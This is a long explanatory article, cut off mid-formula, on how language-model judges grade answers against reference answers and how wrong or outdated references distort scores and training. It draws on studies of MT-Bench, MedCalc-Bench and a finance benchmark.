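# Grading AI answers against reference answers, and what happens when the references are wrong or out of date

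## How a language-model judge grades against a reference answer

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. A short program can mark multiple-choice answers by checking whether the model picked the right letter. Free-form answers, which a model writes in its own words, are much harder to mark, and since about 2023 researchers have increasingly used a second language model, called the judge, to mark them. The model being tested is the candidate model, and its answer is the candidate answer. In many tests the judge also sees a reference answer, which the makers of the test supply as the standard of comparison. People often call it a gold answer, which implies that it is correct.

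Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, describe grading as deciding whether an answer belongs to the question's set of correct answers. If the set has only one member, a program can compare the two strings. Free-form answers are harder to grade because, for most questions of interest, the set holds more paraphrases than anyone could write down. Multiple choice reduces the set to one member, but it also changes the task, because the model only has to tell a right answer from a few wrong ones and never has to produce it.

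Older methods of automatic marking only partly solved this problem. In exact match, a program puts both answers into lower case, removes punctuation and articles, and accepts the candidate answer only if it then appears in the list of gold answers (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*). Other metrics give partial credit for shared words, but Badshah and Sajjad (2024) object in *Reference-Guided Verdict* that such metrics measure surface form. "The treaty came into force in 1951" and "The treaty never came into force in 1951" have opposite meanings but differ by only one word. Human graders would notice the difference, but they are slow and expensive. The older methods are still used as a first pass. In the search tests of *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), a program looks for an exact match, and the judge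 checks only the answers that don't match.

### What the judge receives and returns

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) sets out the basic formats. In single grading, the judge receives a question and one answer and returns a grade. Zheng and colleagues ask the judge for a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10. In tests of factual knowledge, the judge more often returns only "correct" or "incorrect". In pairwise grading, the judge receives a question and two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. A judge may favour the answer it reads first, so Zheng and colleagues run each comparison twice with the order swapped, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins.

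In either format, the judge sees the question and the candidate answer or answers. Grading is reference-guided if the judge also sees a reference answer, and reference-free if it doesn't. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) writes reference-guided grading as v = LLM(q, r, c), where q is the question, r the reference, c the candidate answer and v the verdict.

Suppose the question is how long a full 240-litre tank takes to empty if it drains at 1.5 litres per second. The reference answer is "160 seconds". The candidate model writes: "After one minute the tank still holds 150 litres. It is empty after 2 minutes and 40 seconds."

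The judge first extracts the final answer. The text contains several quantities, but only "2 minutes and 40 seconds" answers the question. The judge then tests for equivalence, checking whether the answer and the reference mean the same thing despite differences in words, notation or units. Two minutes and 40 seconds is 160 seconds, which matches the reference, so the verdict is "correct". If the candidate model had written "2.4 minutes", the judge would have converted that to 144 seconds and marked it "incorrect". The judge didn't have to divide 240 by 1.5 in either case.

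Real prompts follow much the same steps. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions from subject experts, has the judge copy out the final answer, explain whether it differs meaningfully from the reference, and finish with yes or no. The judge must not solve the problem itself or argue for another answer. The prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) similarly bars the judge from using external knowledge and tells it to ignore the reasoning behind the final answer.

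Even so, matching can take some skill. In Phan and colleagues' worked example, the reference is cos(π/n) / (2 + 2cos(π/n)) and the candidate answer is cot(π/n) / (2cot(π/2n)). A judge needs a half-angle identity to see that the two are equal. Test makers also have to decide how far an answer may differ from the reference. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a science benchmark from OpenAI, accepts a rearranged formula, another name for the same compound, or a number that agrees after rounding, so that 6.69 matches 6.7. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a test of short factual questions, includes the permitted margin in each numeric reference answer, and a count of 50 or fewer things must match exactly.

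Without a reference, the judge has only the tank question and the candidate's text, so it must either work out the 160 seconds itself or check the candidate's reasoning line by line. If it cannot do the calculation, or repeats a mistake in a plausible derivation, it can accept a wrong answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, therefore recommends references for factual tasks where the judge may lack reliable knowledge. A judge can also answer the question first and then grade against its own answer, as Zheng and colleagues had theirs do, but that answer is only as reliable as the judge.

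Comparing an answer with a reference can be harder than checking it directly, though. Chandak and colleagues mention tasks that ask for a graph (a network of points and lines) with some property, such as containing a loop. It is simple to spot a loop, but it can be laborious to establish that two large graphs are really the same. A correct graph may also differ from the reference.

A judge can also overrule a reference by grading against its own answer instead of the one the test maker supplied. *Judging Against the Reference* treats this as a failure because an ideal judge follows the reference it is given. That is reasonable when the reference is right, but a judge that always follows its references will also carry their mistakes into the scores.

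### References, rubrics and baselines

Judges also use two things that are easy to confuse with reference answers. The first is a rubric, which is a list of criteria, usually with points attached. For the tank problem, a rubric might award one point for dividing volume by rate and another for reaching 160 seconds. FrontierScience uses both references and rubrics. Its olympiad questions have short reference answers, while each of its open-ended research questions has a ten-point rubric, with items such as writing down a particular equation. An answer needs seven points to count as a success. With a rubric, a judge can give credit to an answer that nobody wrote in advance, if it meets the criteria. The criteria may also be wrong, and Wang and colleagues tell the judge to apply them even where it finds them wrong.

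The judge in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) receives both a rubric and a gold answer from the instructor's solution to the business case. In this report, "rubric" means only the criteria, although Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, uses it for the whole scoring standard, including the official answer.

A baseline answer comes from a fixed model that test makers choose for comparison. The judge compares each candidate answer with the baseline answer, which yields a win rate against that model. Unlike a reference answer, a baseline isn't presumed to be correct. A candidate answer that improves on the baseline wins the comparison, whereas one that improves on a reference has, strictly speaking, failed to match it.

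### How a correct answer can fail to match

In the mildest case, the candidate answer differs from the reference only in form. In an example from Kamalloo and colleagues, the reference has "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and the candidate answer has "B. R. Ambedkar". The reference is correct, and a better judge solves the problem. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) classes such cases as grader errors, separate from benchmark errors, where the question or its reference solution is at fault. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that grader errors take more work to find, because reviewers have to read the models' answers as well as the question and its key.

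A reference can also be wrong from the start. For example, a test maker might swap two digits when recording the number of minutes in a week, writing 10,800 instead of 10,080. A judge that follows the reference will then reject the correct answer every time.

Other references are outdated, meaning that they were right, or the best available, when they were written but no longer are. A test maker who asked in 2022 how many countries belong to NATO would have recorded 30, but the answer became 31 when Finland joined in April 2023. Including a date in the question prevents some of these errors. Phan and colleagues instructed their reviewers to make sure that questions about law were time-bounded, for instance by adding "as of 2024".

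Sometimes a reference is correct but too narrow. Kamalloo and colleagues give the example of a question asking what the city of Beijing was previously known as. The gold answer is "Peking", but "Jicheng", a much older name, is also correct. The two names are not equivalent, so comparing them can't show that "Jicheng" is correct. The judge would have to use knowledge of Chinese history that isn't in the reference. The usual remedy is to list several references, but Chandak and colleagues warn that when there are distinct correct answers, matching offers no guarantees if the list omits some of them.

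An ambiguous question can also make the judge reject a valid answer. "How far is it from London to Paris?" has one answer in a straight line and a larger one by road. If the reference gives one distance, the judge will reject the other. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* counts a missing assumption as a benchmark error only if the answer depends on it and a reader could not infer it unambiguously from the question, which seems a fair standard.

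A reference is unsound if grading against it rejects some correct answers because the reference is wrong, outdated or too narrow, or because its question is ambiguous. Even a sound reference can be worse than the answer being graded. Suppose the question is why leaves turn yellow in autumn, and the reference is "because the days get shorter and colder". That is acceptable, but a candidate answer is better if it explains that the green pigment breaks down and uncovers yellow pigments that were already there. This matters most in open-ended pairwise grading, where the reference serves as an example of quality. One of the prompts in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tells the judge to pick whichever output is more similar to the reference. A judge following that prompt could choose a vague remark about the weather over the explanation.

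### Counting the mistakes

A judge makes a false rejection when it marks a correct candidate answer wrong, and a false acceptance when it marks a wrong one correct. Unsound references tend to cause false rejections, but *HLE-Verified* (2026) points out that a reference that is simply wrong can cause both errors. For example, a candidate model that makes the same slip as the reference and answers 10,800 minutes gets the point. Judges also make both errors when nothing is wrong with the reference.

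To find out how often a judge errs, researchers compare its verdicts with those of human graders. The plain percentage of agreement can mislead, because two graders who both mark most answers correct will agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give the formula

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

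where p<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of agreement and p<sub>e</sub> the share to expect by chance, given how often each grader uses each mark. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and a negative value is worse than chance. Suppose a human and a judge both grade the same 100 answers:

| | Judge: correct | Judge: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: correct | 72 | 8 | 80 |
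| Human: incorrect | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The judge and the human agree on 72 + 12 = 84 answers, so p<sub>o</sub> is 0.84. Each marks 80 per cent of answers correct, so by chance they would both mark an answer correct 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the time and both mark it incorrect 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the time, which makes p<sub>e</sub> 0.68. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A judge that marked every answer correct without reading it would agree with this human 80 per cent of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

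If the human is always right, the table shows eight false rejections and eight false acceptances, but that assumption may not hold. Badshah and Sajjad and Chandak and colleagues gave their human graders the reference answers. Kamalloo and colleagues showed theirs only questions and answers, without revealing which answers were gold, and let them use a search engine. When the humans grade from the same reference as the judge, a high kappa shows that the judge matches answers well, but not that the reference is right, because an error in the reference misleads both graders in the same way.

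A reference lets a judge grade questions that it could not answer itself, but it also fixes in advance what counts as correct. Fixing the answer does little harm while candidate models fail mostly on questions whose references are sound. As the models improve, a growing share of their remaining "errors" may be correct answers that don't match the references, and at some point even a flawless model could score no higher. Whether a reference improves measurement or limits it depends on where the reference came from and how good the candidate models have become, so the same test can go from useful to limiting from one year to the next.

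## References written by language models: MT-Bench and a clinical calculation test

Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench in 2023 to find out how far a language model could replace human graders. It has 80 two-part questions for chat models, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, roleplay, mathematics and reasoning. Their main judge was GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. Leaving out ties, it picked the same winner as a human expert in 85 per cent of comparisons, while two human experts agreed with each other in about 81 per cent. But it wrongly graded answers to some mathematics problems that it could solve itself.

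### Wrong answers that GPT-4 could have caught

One question is about the total cost of five science-fiction novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each, which is $280. One candidate model answered $115 and the other answered $295. As judge, GPT-4 correctly calculated the three subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and marked the second answer as accurate. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 the question alone, it answered $280.

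In another example, oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas, and the question is whether bananas cost more than the other two fruits. Both candidate models said no. GPT-4, as the judge, accepted both wrong answers, although it got the question right on its own. Two other judges, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, had a similar weakness. Swapping the order of the answers is unlikely to help much, because the prompt contains the wrong answers in either order.

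To measure the problem, they took ten maths questions and the answers of two fairly weak models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers in both orders, which makes 20 verdicts. A verdict counted as a failure if GPT-4 said that an incorrect answer was correct. They tried three ways of judging:

| What GPT-4 had to do | Failures out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Compare the two answers (default prompt) | 14 |
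| Solve the problem first, then compare, all in one response | 6 |
| Compare the answers with a reference that it had written earlier, without seeing them | 3 |

Asking the judge to reason first removed more than half of the failures, but the judge didn't always reason independently. One question asks how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. The answer is 19, the integers from −14 to 4. GPT-4 answered correctly when given the question alone. One candidate model derived the right range but miscounted the integers in it as 20. When GPT-4 acted as judge, it was told to solve the problem independently, but it reproduced that candidate's derivation almost word for word, including the miscount, and marked the correct answer of 19 as wrong.

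Zheng and colleagues conclude that the judge can still be misled by its context. A language model writes its response piece by piece, and each piece depends on all the text before it. If the candidate answers come first, the model can continue from a fluent derivation that contains a slip, even when it is told to think independently. In the third method, GPT-4 wrote its own answer in a separate run where the prompt held only the question, so it could still make a mistake but couldn't copy one from a candidate. Grading was also easier afterward, because seeing that 295 is not 280 takes less work than adding up the books again.

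The test used only ten questions, so the difference between 6 and 3 failures could easily be luck, though the drop from 14 to 3 is probably real. The table also counts only false acceptances, so it wouldn't show whether the judge had started to reject correct answers, which is the main risk of a wrong reference. Both candidate models were poor at maths, so there can't have been many correct answers to reject.

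### Fifteen faulty references out of forty

GPT-4's answers became the standard references for the 20 maths and reasoning questions in MT-Bench. Each question has two parts, so there are 40 references. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) followed a lead from the AI company Inflection and checked all 40 by hand. It found that 15 (37.5 per cent) were incorrect or inconsistent. The paper calls a reference inconsistent when its final answer is right but its reasoning is invalid, so the share of wrong final answers is somewhat lower than 37.5 per cent. Invalid reasoning can still matter if the judge compares the steps as well as the result.

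One of the faulty references concerns the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 chose a suitable formula:

Area = ½ |x<sub>1</sub>(y<sub>2</sub> − y<sub>3</sub>) + x<sub>2</sub>(y<sub>3</sub> − y<sub>1</sub>) + x<sub>3</sub>(y<sub>1</sub> − y<sub>2</sub>)|

Substituting the coordinates gives ½ |0 × (1 − 3) + (−1) × (3 − 0) + 3 × (0 − 1)|. The three terms are 0, −3 and −3, so the area is ½ × 6 = 3. GPT-4 wrote the second term as +3, so the terms cancelled and the area came out as 0. The reference also contains the explanation that the three points lie on a straight line and form no triangle. A rough sketch would have shown the error, since (0, 0) and (3, 3) are on the line y = x and (−1, 1) is well off it.

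A judge that follows this reference will reject the answer 3 and accept the answer 0 every time, for every model tested. Without a reference, GPT-4 might have made the same sign error in one run and avoided it in the next, and the mistakes would have partly averaged out. The reference may also favour GPT-4 as a candidate, because GPT-4 is presumably more likely than other models to repeat its own mistakes.

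Krumdick and colleagues corrected the references and kept the questions.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Expert references work better where they exist, but self-written references are easy to produce, and for many questions no others are available. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), Lin, Wei and colleagues tested when a judge's own answers are good enough to use as references. They used 11 judge models and sampled 100 questions from each of 21 tasks, including school maths, multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, and writing. Three weaker models wrote the candidate answers, and the judges marked each one correct or incorrect. Each judge also answered every question itself.

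The judges were generally better at grading questions they had answered correctly. Their leniency is a simpler explanation for this than their knowledge of the answers. On MMLU Pro, the multiple-choice set, they marked between 11 and 22 percentage points too many answers as correct. If a question is easy, the judge and the candidate model usually both answer it correctly, so a lenient judge will usually grade the candidate correctly whether or not it uses what it knows.

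Lin and colleagues therefore calculated a partial correlation, which measures how two things vary together once a third is held fixed. For each question, let G be 1 if the judge answered it correctly, J be 1 if the judge's verdict was right, and A be 1 if the candidate answer was correct. If r<sub>GJ</sub> is the ordinary correlation between G and J, and likewise for the other pairs, the partial correlation is

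r<sub>GJ|A</sub> = (r<sub>GJ</sub> − r<sub>GA</sub> r<sub>JA</sub>) / √((1 − r<sub>GA</sub>²)(1 − r<sub>JA</sub>²))

A value near 0 means that, among candidate answers of equal correctness, whether a judge can solve a question has little to do with whether it grades that question well. The paper reports values for all 33 combinations of judge and dataset for three of the datasets. When the judges only reasoned before giving a verdict, 25 of the 33 values were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. So a judge could often solve a problem and still misgrade it, as GPT-4 did with the bookstore question.

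Then they put the judge's earlier answer into the prompt as the reference. The average correlation rose by about 0.35, and 22 of the 33 values were now above 0.5. For Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU Pro, for example, the correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.57.

However, a higher correlation means only that the verdicts depend more on the judge's own answers, which can make the grading better or worse. On MMLU Pro, self-written references beat plain reasoning only for judges that could answer more than half of the questions themselves. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to differ between datasets.

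When the judge's own answer is wrong, it may reject a candidate's correct answer for not matching. The prompt presents the judge's earlier answer as "a reference answer" without indicating whether it is reliable. In an extreme case, suppose a judge can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and grades strictly by its own answers. A perfect candidate model would score 60, while a second copy of the judge that gave the same answers would score 100.

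Real judges are less strict than that, and the prompt in this study also included an instruction to solve the problem again before comparing. Still, Lin and colleagues advise using self-written references only with judges that are strong in the subject. Showing that a judge is strong enough has to come first, and it requires at least a sample of questions with answers that people have checked.

### A medical test with answers from GPT-4

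Checking a reference answer in medicine may require a physician to read a patient's notes, so it is more tempting to let a language model supply the answers than it is for a problem like finding the area of a triangle. MedCalc-Bench is a medical test published in 2024 by researchers at the US National Institutes of Health and five medical schools. Each question gives a model a patient note and asks for one of 55 standard medical scores. The LACE score, for instance, estimates the risk that a patient will soon be back in hospital. A patient with a four-day stay (4 points), an emergency admission (3), moderate other illness (2) and two recent emergency visits (2) scores 11.

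The grader is a simple program that accepts a number within 5 per cent of the reference and requires dates to match exactly. No language model reads the candidate answer, so this case concerns references rather than judges, and nothing in the process can override a bad reference.

GPT-3.5 matched patient notes to suitable scores, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts from each note, and scripts written by the researchers calculated the reference score from those facts. This produced about 11,000 questions. The researchers reviewed the 1,047 questions in the test set by hand.

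Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) rechecked the test set in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*. They used a newer language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to decide which questions physicians should look at, because the physicians' time was scarce.

They began with an inexpensive audit. Gemini received the note, the question, the reference and the facts GPT-4 had extracted, and could search the web for the scoring rules. It audited each question five times, and a reference counted as a likely error only if Gemini objected to it at least four times. By that standard, 279 of the 1,047 questions (26.6 per cent) had references that were likely wrong. A physician on the team reviewed seven of these and agreed with Gemini on all seven.

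Next, Gemini recalculated every score. This time it saw only the note and the question, so the old reference couldn't influence it. The same precaution had helped GPT-4 in 2023. Gemini could run code, and it could answer "unknown" if the note lacked something essential. It again ran five times on each question, and a new reference generally required four runs to agree. This produced new references for 887 questions. In 220 of these the new value differed from the old one by more than 5 per cent, and in another 66 the new answer was "unknown". These 286 questions make up 27.3 per cent of the test set.

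Finally, three physicians on the team worked out 50 of the most disputed scores themselves, in most cases without seeing either reference. Their scores matched the new references in 37 cases and the original ones in 10.

### How many were really wrong

The physicians sided with the original reference in 10 of the 50 disputed cases they examined. That share does not measure the accuracy of the whole benchmark, because the team chose these questions for how much the two references disagreed. But it suggests that Ye and colleagues may be overestimating when they say at least 27 per cent of the references are likely to be wrong or impossible to calculate. If the 50 cases are typical of all 286, about 229 of the original references were wrong, which is nearer 22 per cent of the test set.

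The true number may be higher. The 27.3 per cent includes none of the 160 questions on which Gemini's runs did not agree, and those are probably harder than average. Gemini may also have repeated some of GPT-4's errors, which would then look like agreement. The same model produced both the 26.6 and 27.3 per cent figures, so their close match is less reassuring than it seems. Another team, working from a clinician's review, had recommended removing only 10.3 per cent of the questions. About a fifth to a quarter seems a reasonable guess, but even 10.3 per cent is a lot for a test on which models' scores differ by a few points.

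The new references are also far from perfect. They did not match the physicians' answers in 13 of the 50 cases, though some of those 13 may be the physician's error, since only one physician worked on each case. For most of the test set, Ye and colleagues replace an older language model's answers with those of a better one.

### Where the errors came from

Sometimes GPT-4 misread the note. One question asks for a patient's albumin-corrected anion gap, a measure of acid in the blood. Calculating it requires the level of albumin, a blood protein, which the note doesn't give. GPT-4 recorded the haemoglobin level in the note, 17.1 grams per decilitre, as the albumin level. No living patient has that much albumin; a normal level is around 4. The script then correctly calculated the reference from this wrong value. Sodium minus chloride and bicarbonate is 136 − 101 − 5 = 30, the correction for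 albumin is 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −32.75, and the reference became −2.75. The right response is that the note doesn't contain enough information. The grading program would reject that response and accept −2.75 from a model that also mistook haemoglobin for albumin.

In other cases the question made no sense for the patient. One asked for a sodium correction meant for patients with very high blood sugar, but this patient's blood sugar was dangerously low.

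Some errors came from the scripts rather than from GPT-4. A script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates how conscious a patient is, counted one component twice. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, compared all 55 scripts with the medical literature and found more than 20 errors. One script contained the typo "liver_diease" for "liver_disease". The program still ran, but it gave every patient with liver disease zero points for the condition.

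Some of the references are better described as outdated or too narrow. Ye and colleagues mention converting methadone doses into equivalent morphine doses. Older US guidance multiplied daily doses above 60 milligrams by 12, and the current guidance multiplies by 4.7, so 70 milligrams of methadone becomes either 840 or 329 milligrams of morphine. Some US states still use the older rule. Many notes also cover weeks of a patient's care, and the question doesn't say which day the score is for. A physician could defend more than one answer in these cases, but the program accepts only one. One fix in Krohn-Grimberghe's list replaces a liver score with its newer version, which also looks more like an update than a correction.

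The benchmark's makers have released several revisions since November 2025, including one called MedCalc-Bench Verified, but problems remain. Krohn-Grimberghe gave a mid-range model the scoring rules along with each of the 1,100 questions in that version, and it answered 902 correctly. GPT-5.2-Thinking, a much stronger model, then solved 140 of the other 198. Of the 58 that neither model got right, Krohn-Grimberghe attributes 29 to the model and 19 to the references or the grading, and calls 10 ambiguous. One mismatched name in the script for APACHE II, a score used in intensive care, accounts for 10 of the 19. This breakdown relies partly on GPT-5.2-Thinking's own assessment, so the exact split is uncertain. Still, when a strong model has the formulas, about a third of its remaining "errors" may come from the references or the grading.

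Wrong references had a large effect on published scores. In a later version of their paper, Ye and colleagues tested four leading models from February 2026 on the 887 questions with new references. The models scored between 62.5 and 69.4 per cent against the original references, and the same answers scored 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the new ones. Perhaps up to 7 points of the gain come from questions where the new reference is "unknown", because under the old references models could never earn a point by declining to answer. Another part may come from mistakes that these models share with Gemini. Even so, the old scores were clearly too low. Anthropic quoted MedCalc-Bench results when it launched Claude for Healthcare in January 2026, and Ye and colleagues' attempt to reproduce those figures suggests that they rest on the original references.

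### Training on wrong references

Developers also use references to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a question many times, a program rewards the attempts that match the reference, and training makes answers like the rewarded ones more likely. A wrong reference can therefore teach the model to make the same mistake, in addition to giving a false measure of what the model can do.

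Ye and colleagues tested this on two identical copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Both trained on the same 4,593 questions, in the same order and with the same settings. One copy earned rewards for matching the original references and the other for matching the new ones. The reward for an attempt was

R = 0.1f + 0.9c

where f is 1 if the program could read the answer and c is 1 if the answer matched the reference. Otherwise they are 0. The model made eight attempts at each question, and training strengthened or weakened each attempt according to how far its reward was above or below the average of the eight.

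Suppose a training question has the same flaw as the one about albumin. Seven attempts correctly say "unknown", and one mistakes haemoglobin for albumin and gives the reference answer. The seven correct attempts get 0.1 each and the mistaken one gets 1, for an average of about 0.21. Training then pushes the model towards the mistake with a weight of 0.79 and away from each correct attempt with a weight of 0.11. If the reference were "unknown", training would push the model away from the mistake and towards the correct attempts, with the same weights.

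Before training, both copies agreed with the physicians on 28 per cent of the 50 questions the physicians had worked out. Late in training, the copy trained with the original references averaged 38.4 per cent and the copy trained with the new ones 51.9 per cent. The model therefore improved even with the flawed references, but by much less. The gap of 13.5 points is about seven questions, and the 50 questions were those on which the two sets of references disagreed most. On all 887 test questions with new references, the gap was 8.7 points. This larger comparison somewhat favours the second copy, because the same process produced the references used to train it and those used to grade it.

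Both gaps are smaller than the 27 per cent of references in dispute. One likely reason is that when no attempt matches a wrong reference, all eight readable attempts earn the same 0.1. None is then above average, so the model learns nothing from the question. Errors that a model can easily reproduce, such as a plausible misreading or an outdated formula, should do the most damage.

How far the benefit of better references extends is less clear. Ye and colleagues also tested both copies on a multiple-choice medical exam and two of the revised versions of MedCalc-Bench. The copy with the new references scored higher on all three, but only by 0.2 to 1.9 points. A small gap is unsurprising on the exam, which tests something else, but one would expect a larger gap on revised versions of the same benchmark. Those versions may still contain some of the old errors, which would fit with what Krohn-Grimberghe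 found in one of them. Or the copy with the new references may have partly learned their habits, such as when to answer "unknown", which earn fewer points elsewhere.

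## A finance test with expert answers: which references help a judge

For *No Free Labels*, which also counted the faulty references in MT-Bench, Krumdick and colleagues built a new finance test with help from nine analysts at a financial services company. They used it to measure which kinds of reference make a judge more accurate.

### The questions, the answers and the graders

The test, BFF-Bench (Business and Finance Fundamentals), has 80 two-part conversations, or 160 questions. One question is about a business that leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start, $9,000 after one year and $9,000 after two. The task is to work out how the lease affects the business's 2023 accounts. The reference answer spreads the $21,000 total evenly over the lease, which gives $10,500 a year, or $7,875 for the nine months to December. The business has paid only $3,000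 by then, so it records the other $4,875 as owed. Each question and its reference took about an hour to write, edit and check.

Krumdick and colleagues added the 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, with corrected references. Six models from 2024 each answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best on the finance questions, with 68.1 per cent correct, and Google's small Gemma 2 2B did worst, with 35 per cent.

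Three people graded each answer as "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure", and a single mistake made the whole answer incorrect. All three gave the same definite grade to 54 per cent of the answers. The researchers left out the 14 per cent that had no consensus or a consensus of "not sure".

Every model except Gemma also served as a judge. In single grading, the judge labeled one answer "correct" or "incorrect". In pairwise grading, the judge saw two answers, one always correct and the other incorrect. The researchers ran each judgment five times, took the majority verdict, and measured its agreement with the human consensus using Cohen's kappa.

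### Six kinds of reference

The judges worked with no reference, an unchecked reference they had written themselves, or the human reference. The researchers also tried three other kinds. Verified GPT-4o references were GPT-4o answers that the human graders had marked correct. Random references were human references written for a different question. Wrong references were human references edited to reach a different final answer in the same style. For the telephone lease, a wrong reference might use ten months instead of nine and give $8,750.

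The table gives the kappas for all five judges together. It covers only the questions GPT-4o answered correctly, since only those have a verified GPT-4o reference. The last two columns separate the questions each judge could answer from those it couldn't.

| Reference | All these questions | Judge could answer | Judge could not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Verified GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
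| Random | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Wrong | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

(The overall kappa for random references is higher than both of its parts. That can happen, because the correction for chance depends on how many answers in each group are correct.)

The margins of error are mostly between 0.06 and 0.09, so the gap between the human references and the verified GPT-4o references could be due to chance. Both did clearly better than no reference. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a reference helps because it is correct, whoever wrote it, and that checking a model's answers can replace writing new ones by hand. They also warn that a model that grades with its own answers as references tends to be more lenient towards itself.

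A random reference made little difference overall, but a wrong one cut the kappa by more than half. Presumably, a judge can tell that a text about leases is irrelevant to a question about pensions, but a reference with one altered step looks correct. With a wrong reference, the kappa fell only on questions that the judge could answer, from 0.56 to 0.22. On the others it stayed about the same, because the judge had little knowledge for the wrong reference to override.

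A judge that always followed the wrong references would reject practically every answer, and its kappa would be about 0. Even 0.21 is higher than that because these judges still accepted some correct answers, mostly through faulty reasoning, such as stating that the answer and the reference agreed when they didn't.

Sometimes, though, GPT-4o detected the error. One question was about the difference between an annuity, an insurance product that pays a regular income, and an IRA, an American retirement account with tax advantages. The reference swapped the two definitions, while the candidate model, Microsoft's Phi-4, gave them correctly. GPT-4o pointed out the mistake and marked Phi-4's answer correct, although it had been told in its prompt that the reference is always correct. This verdict was right because GPT-4o's knowledge of the subject was sound. Krumdick and colleagues saw GPT-4o overrule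 a reference several times, but did not see any other judge do it. *Judging Against the Reference* tests overruling under controlled conditions.

### Questions that the judge could not answer itself

GPT-4o got about 60 of the 200 questions wrong. When it judged pairs of answers to those questions, its kappa was 0.30 with no reference, 0.16 with its own answer as the reference, and 0.83 with a human reference. The other judges show a similar pattern on the questions that they had got wrong:

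| Judge (pairwise grading) | No reference | Self-written | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

The last column makes it unlikely that the hard questions are difficult to grade for some reason other than the reference, because the questions and answers are the same in every column and only the reference changes.

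A self-written reference could be worse than none because it commits the judge to an answer before it compares the candidates. Without a reference, a sound derivation in one of the candidate answers may lead the judge to the right result. If the judge's own reference is wrong, a candidate that made the same mistake will win, and if neither candidate made it, the judge has no good basis for choosing. Solving the problem separately keeps the candidates' mistakes out of the judge's solution, as it did in the 2023 maths test, but it also keeps out their correct reasoning.

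The evidence that self-written references are worse is weaker than the evidence that human-written ones are better. The margins of error on GPT-4o's two kappas, 0.30 and 0.16, overlap slightly. Four of the five judges did worse with their own answers and one did the same, but in single grading two of the five did better. Lin and colleagues also found that grading got worse on questions where the judge's own answer was wrong, so the effect is probably real but often small.

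An average over all questions can hide this effect completely. In single grading, self-written references raised GPT-4o's overall kappa from 0.47 to 0.52 and helped three of the other four judges, because the judges could answer most of the questions. That gain offers little reassurance to someone who wants to test a new model that is better than the judge.

Human references also helped a small model grade better than a much larger one that had none. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, reached an overall kappa of 0.63 in single grading with human references, while GPT-4o reached 0.47 without any. A judge still needs some ability to understand what it grades. METEOR, a metric that mostly counts shared words, reached only 0.28 in pairwise grading with the same human references.

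### Know the answer or be given it

Krumdick and colleagues conclude that to trust a judge on correctness, one needs to know either that the judge can answer the question itself or that it has a correct reference.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, turn the rule into a formula. Suppose a judge without a reference works out its own answer and accepts a candidate answer only if the two match. Let c be the probability that the judge's own answer is right, and let k be the number of possible answers. The judge accepts a correct candidate answer with probability c. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the k − 1 wrong answers, it accepts a wrong candidate answer with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1). The paper measures the judge by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

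AUC = ½ (1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1))

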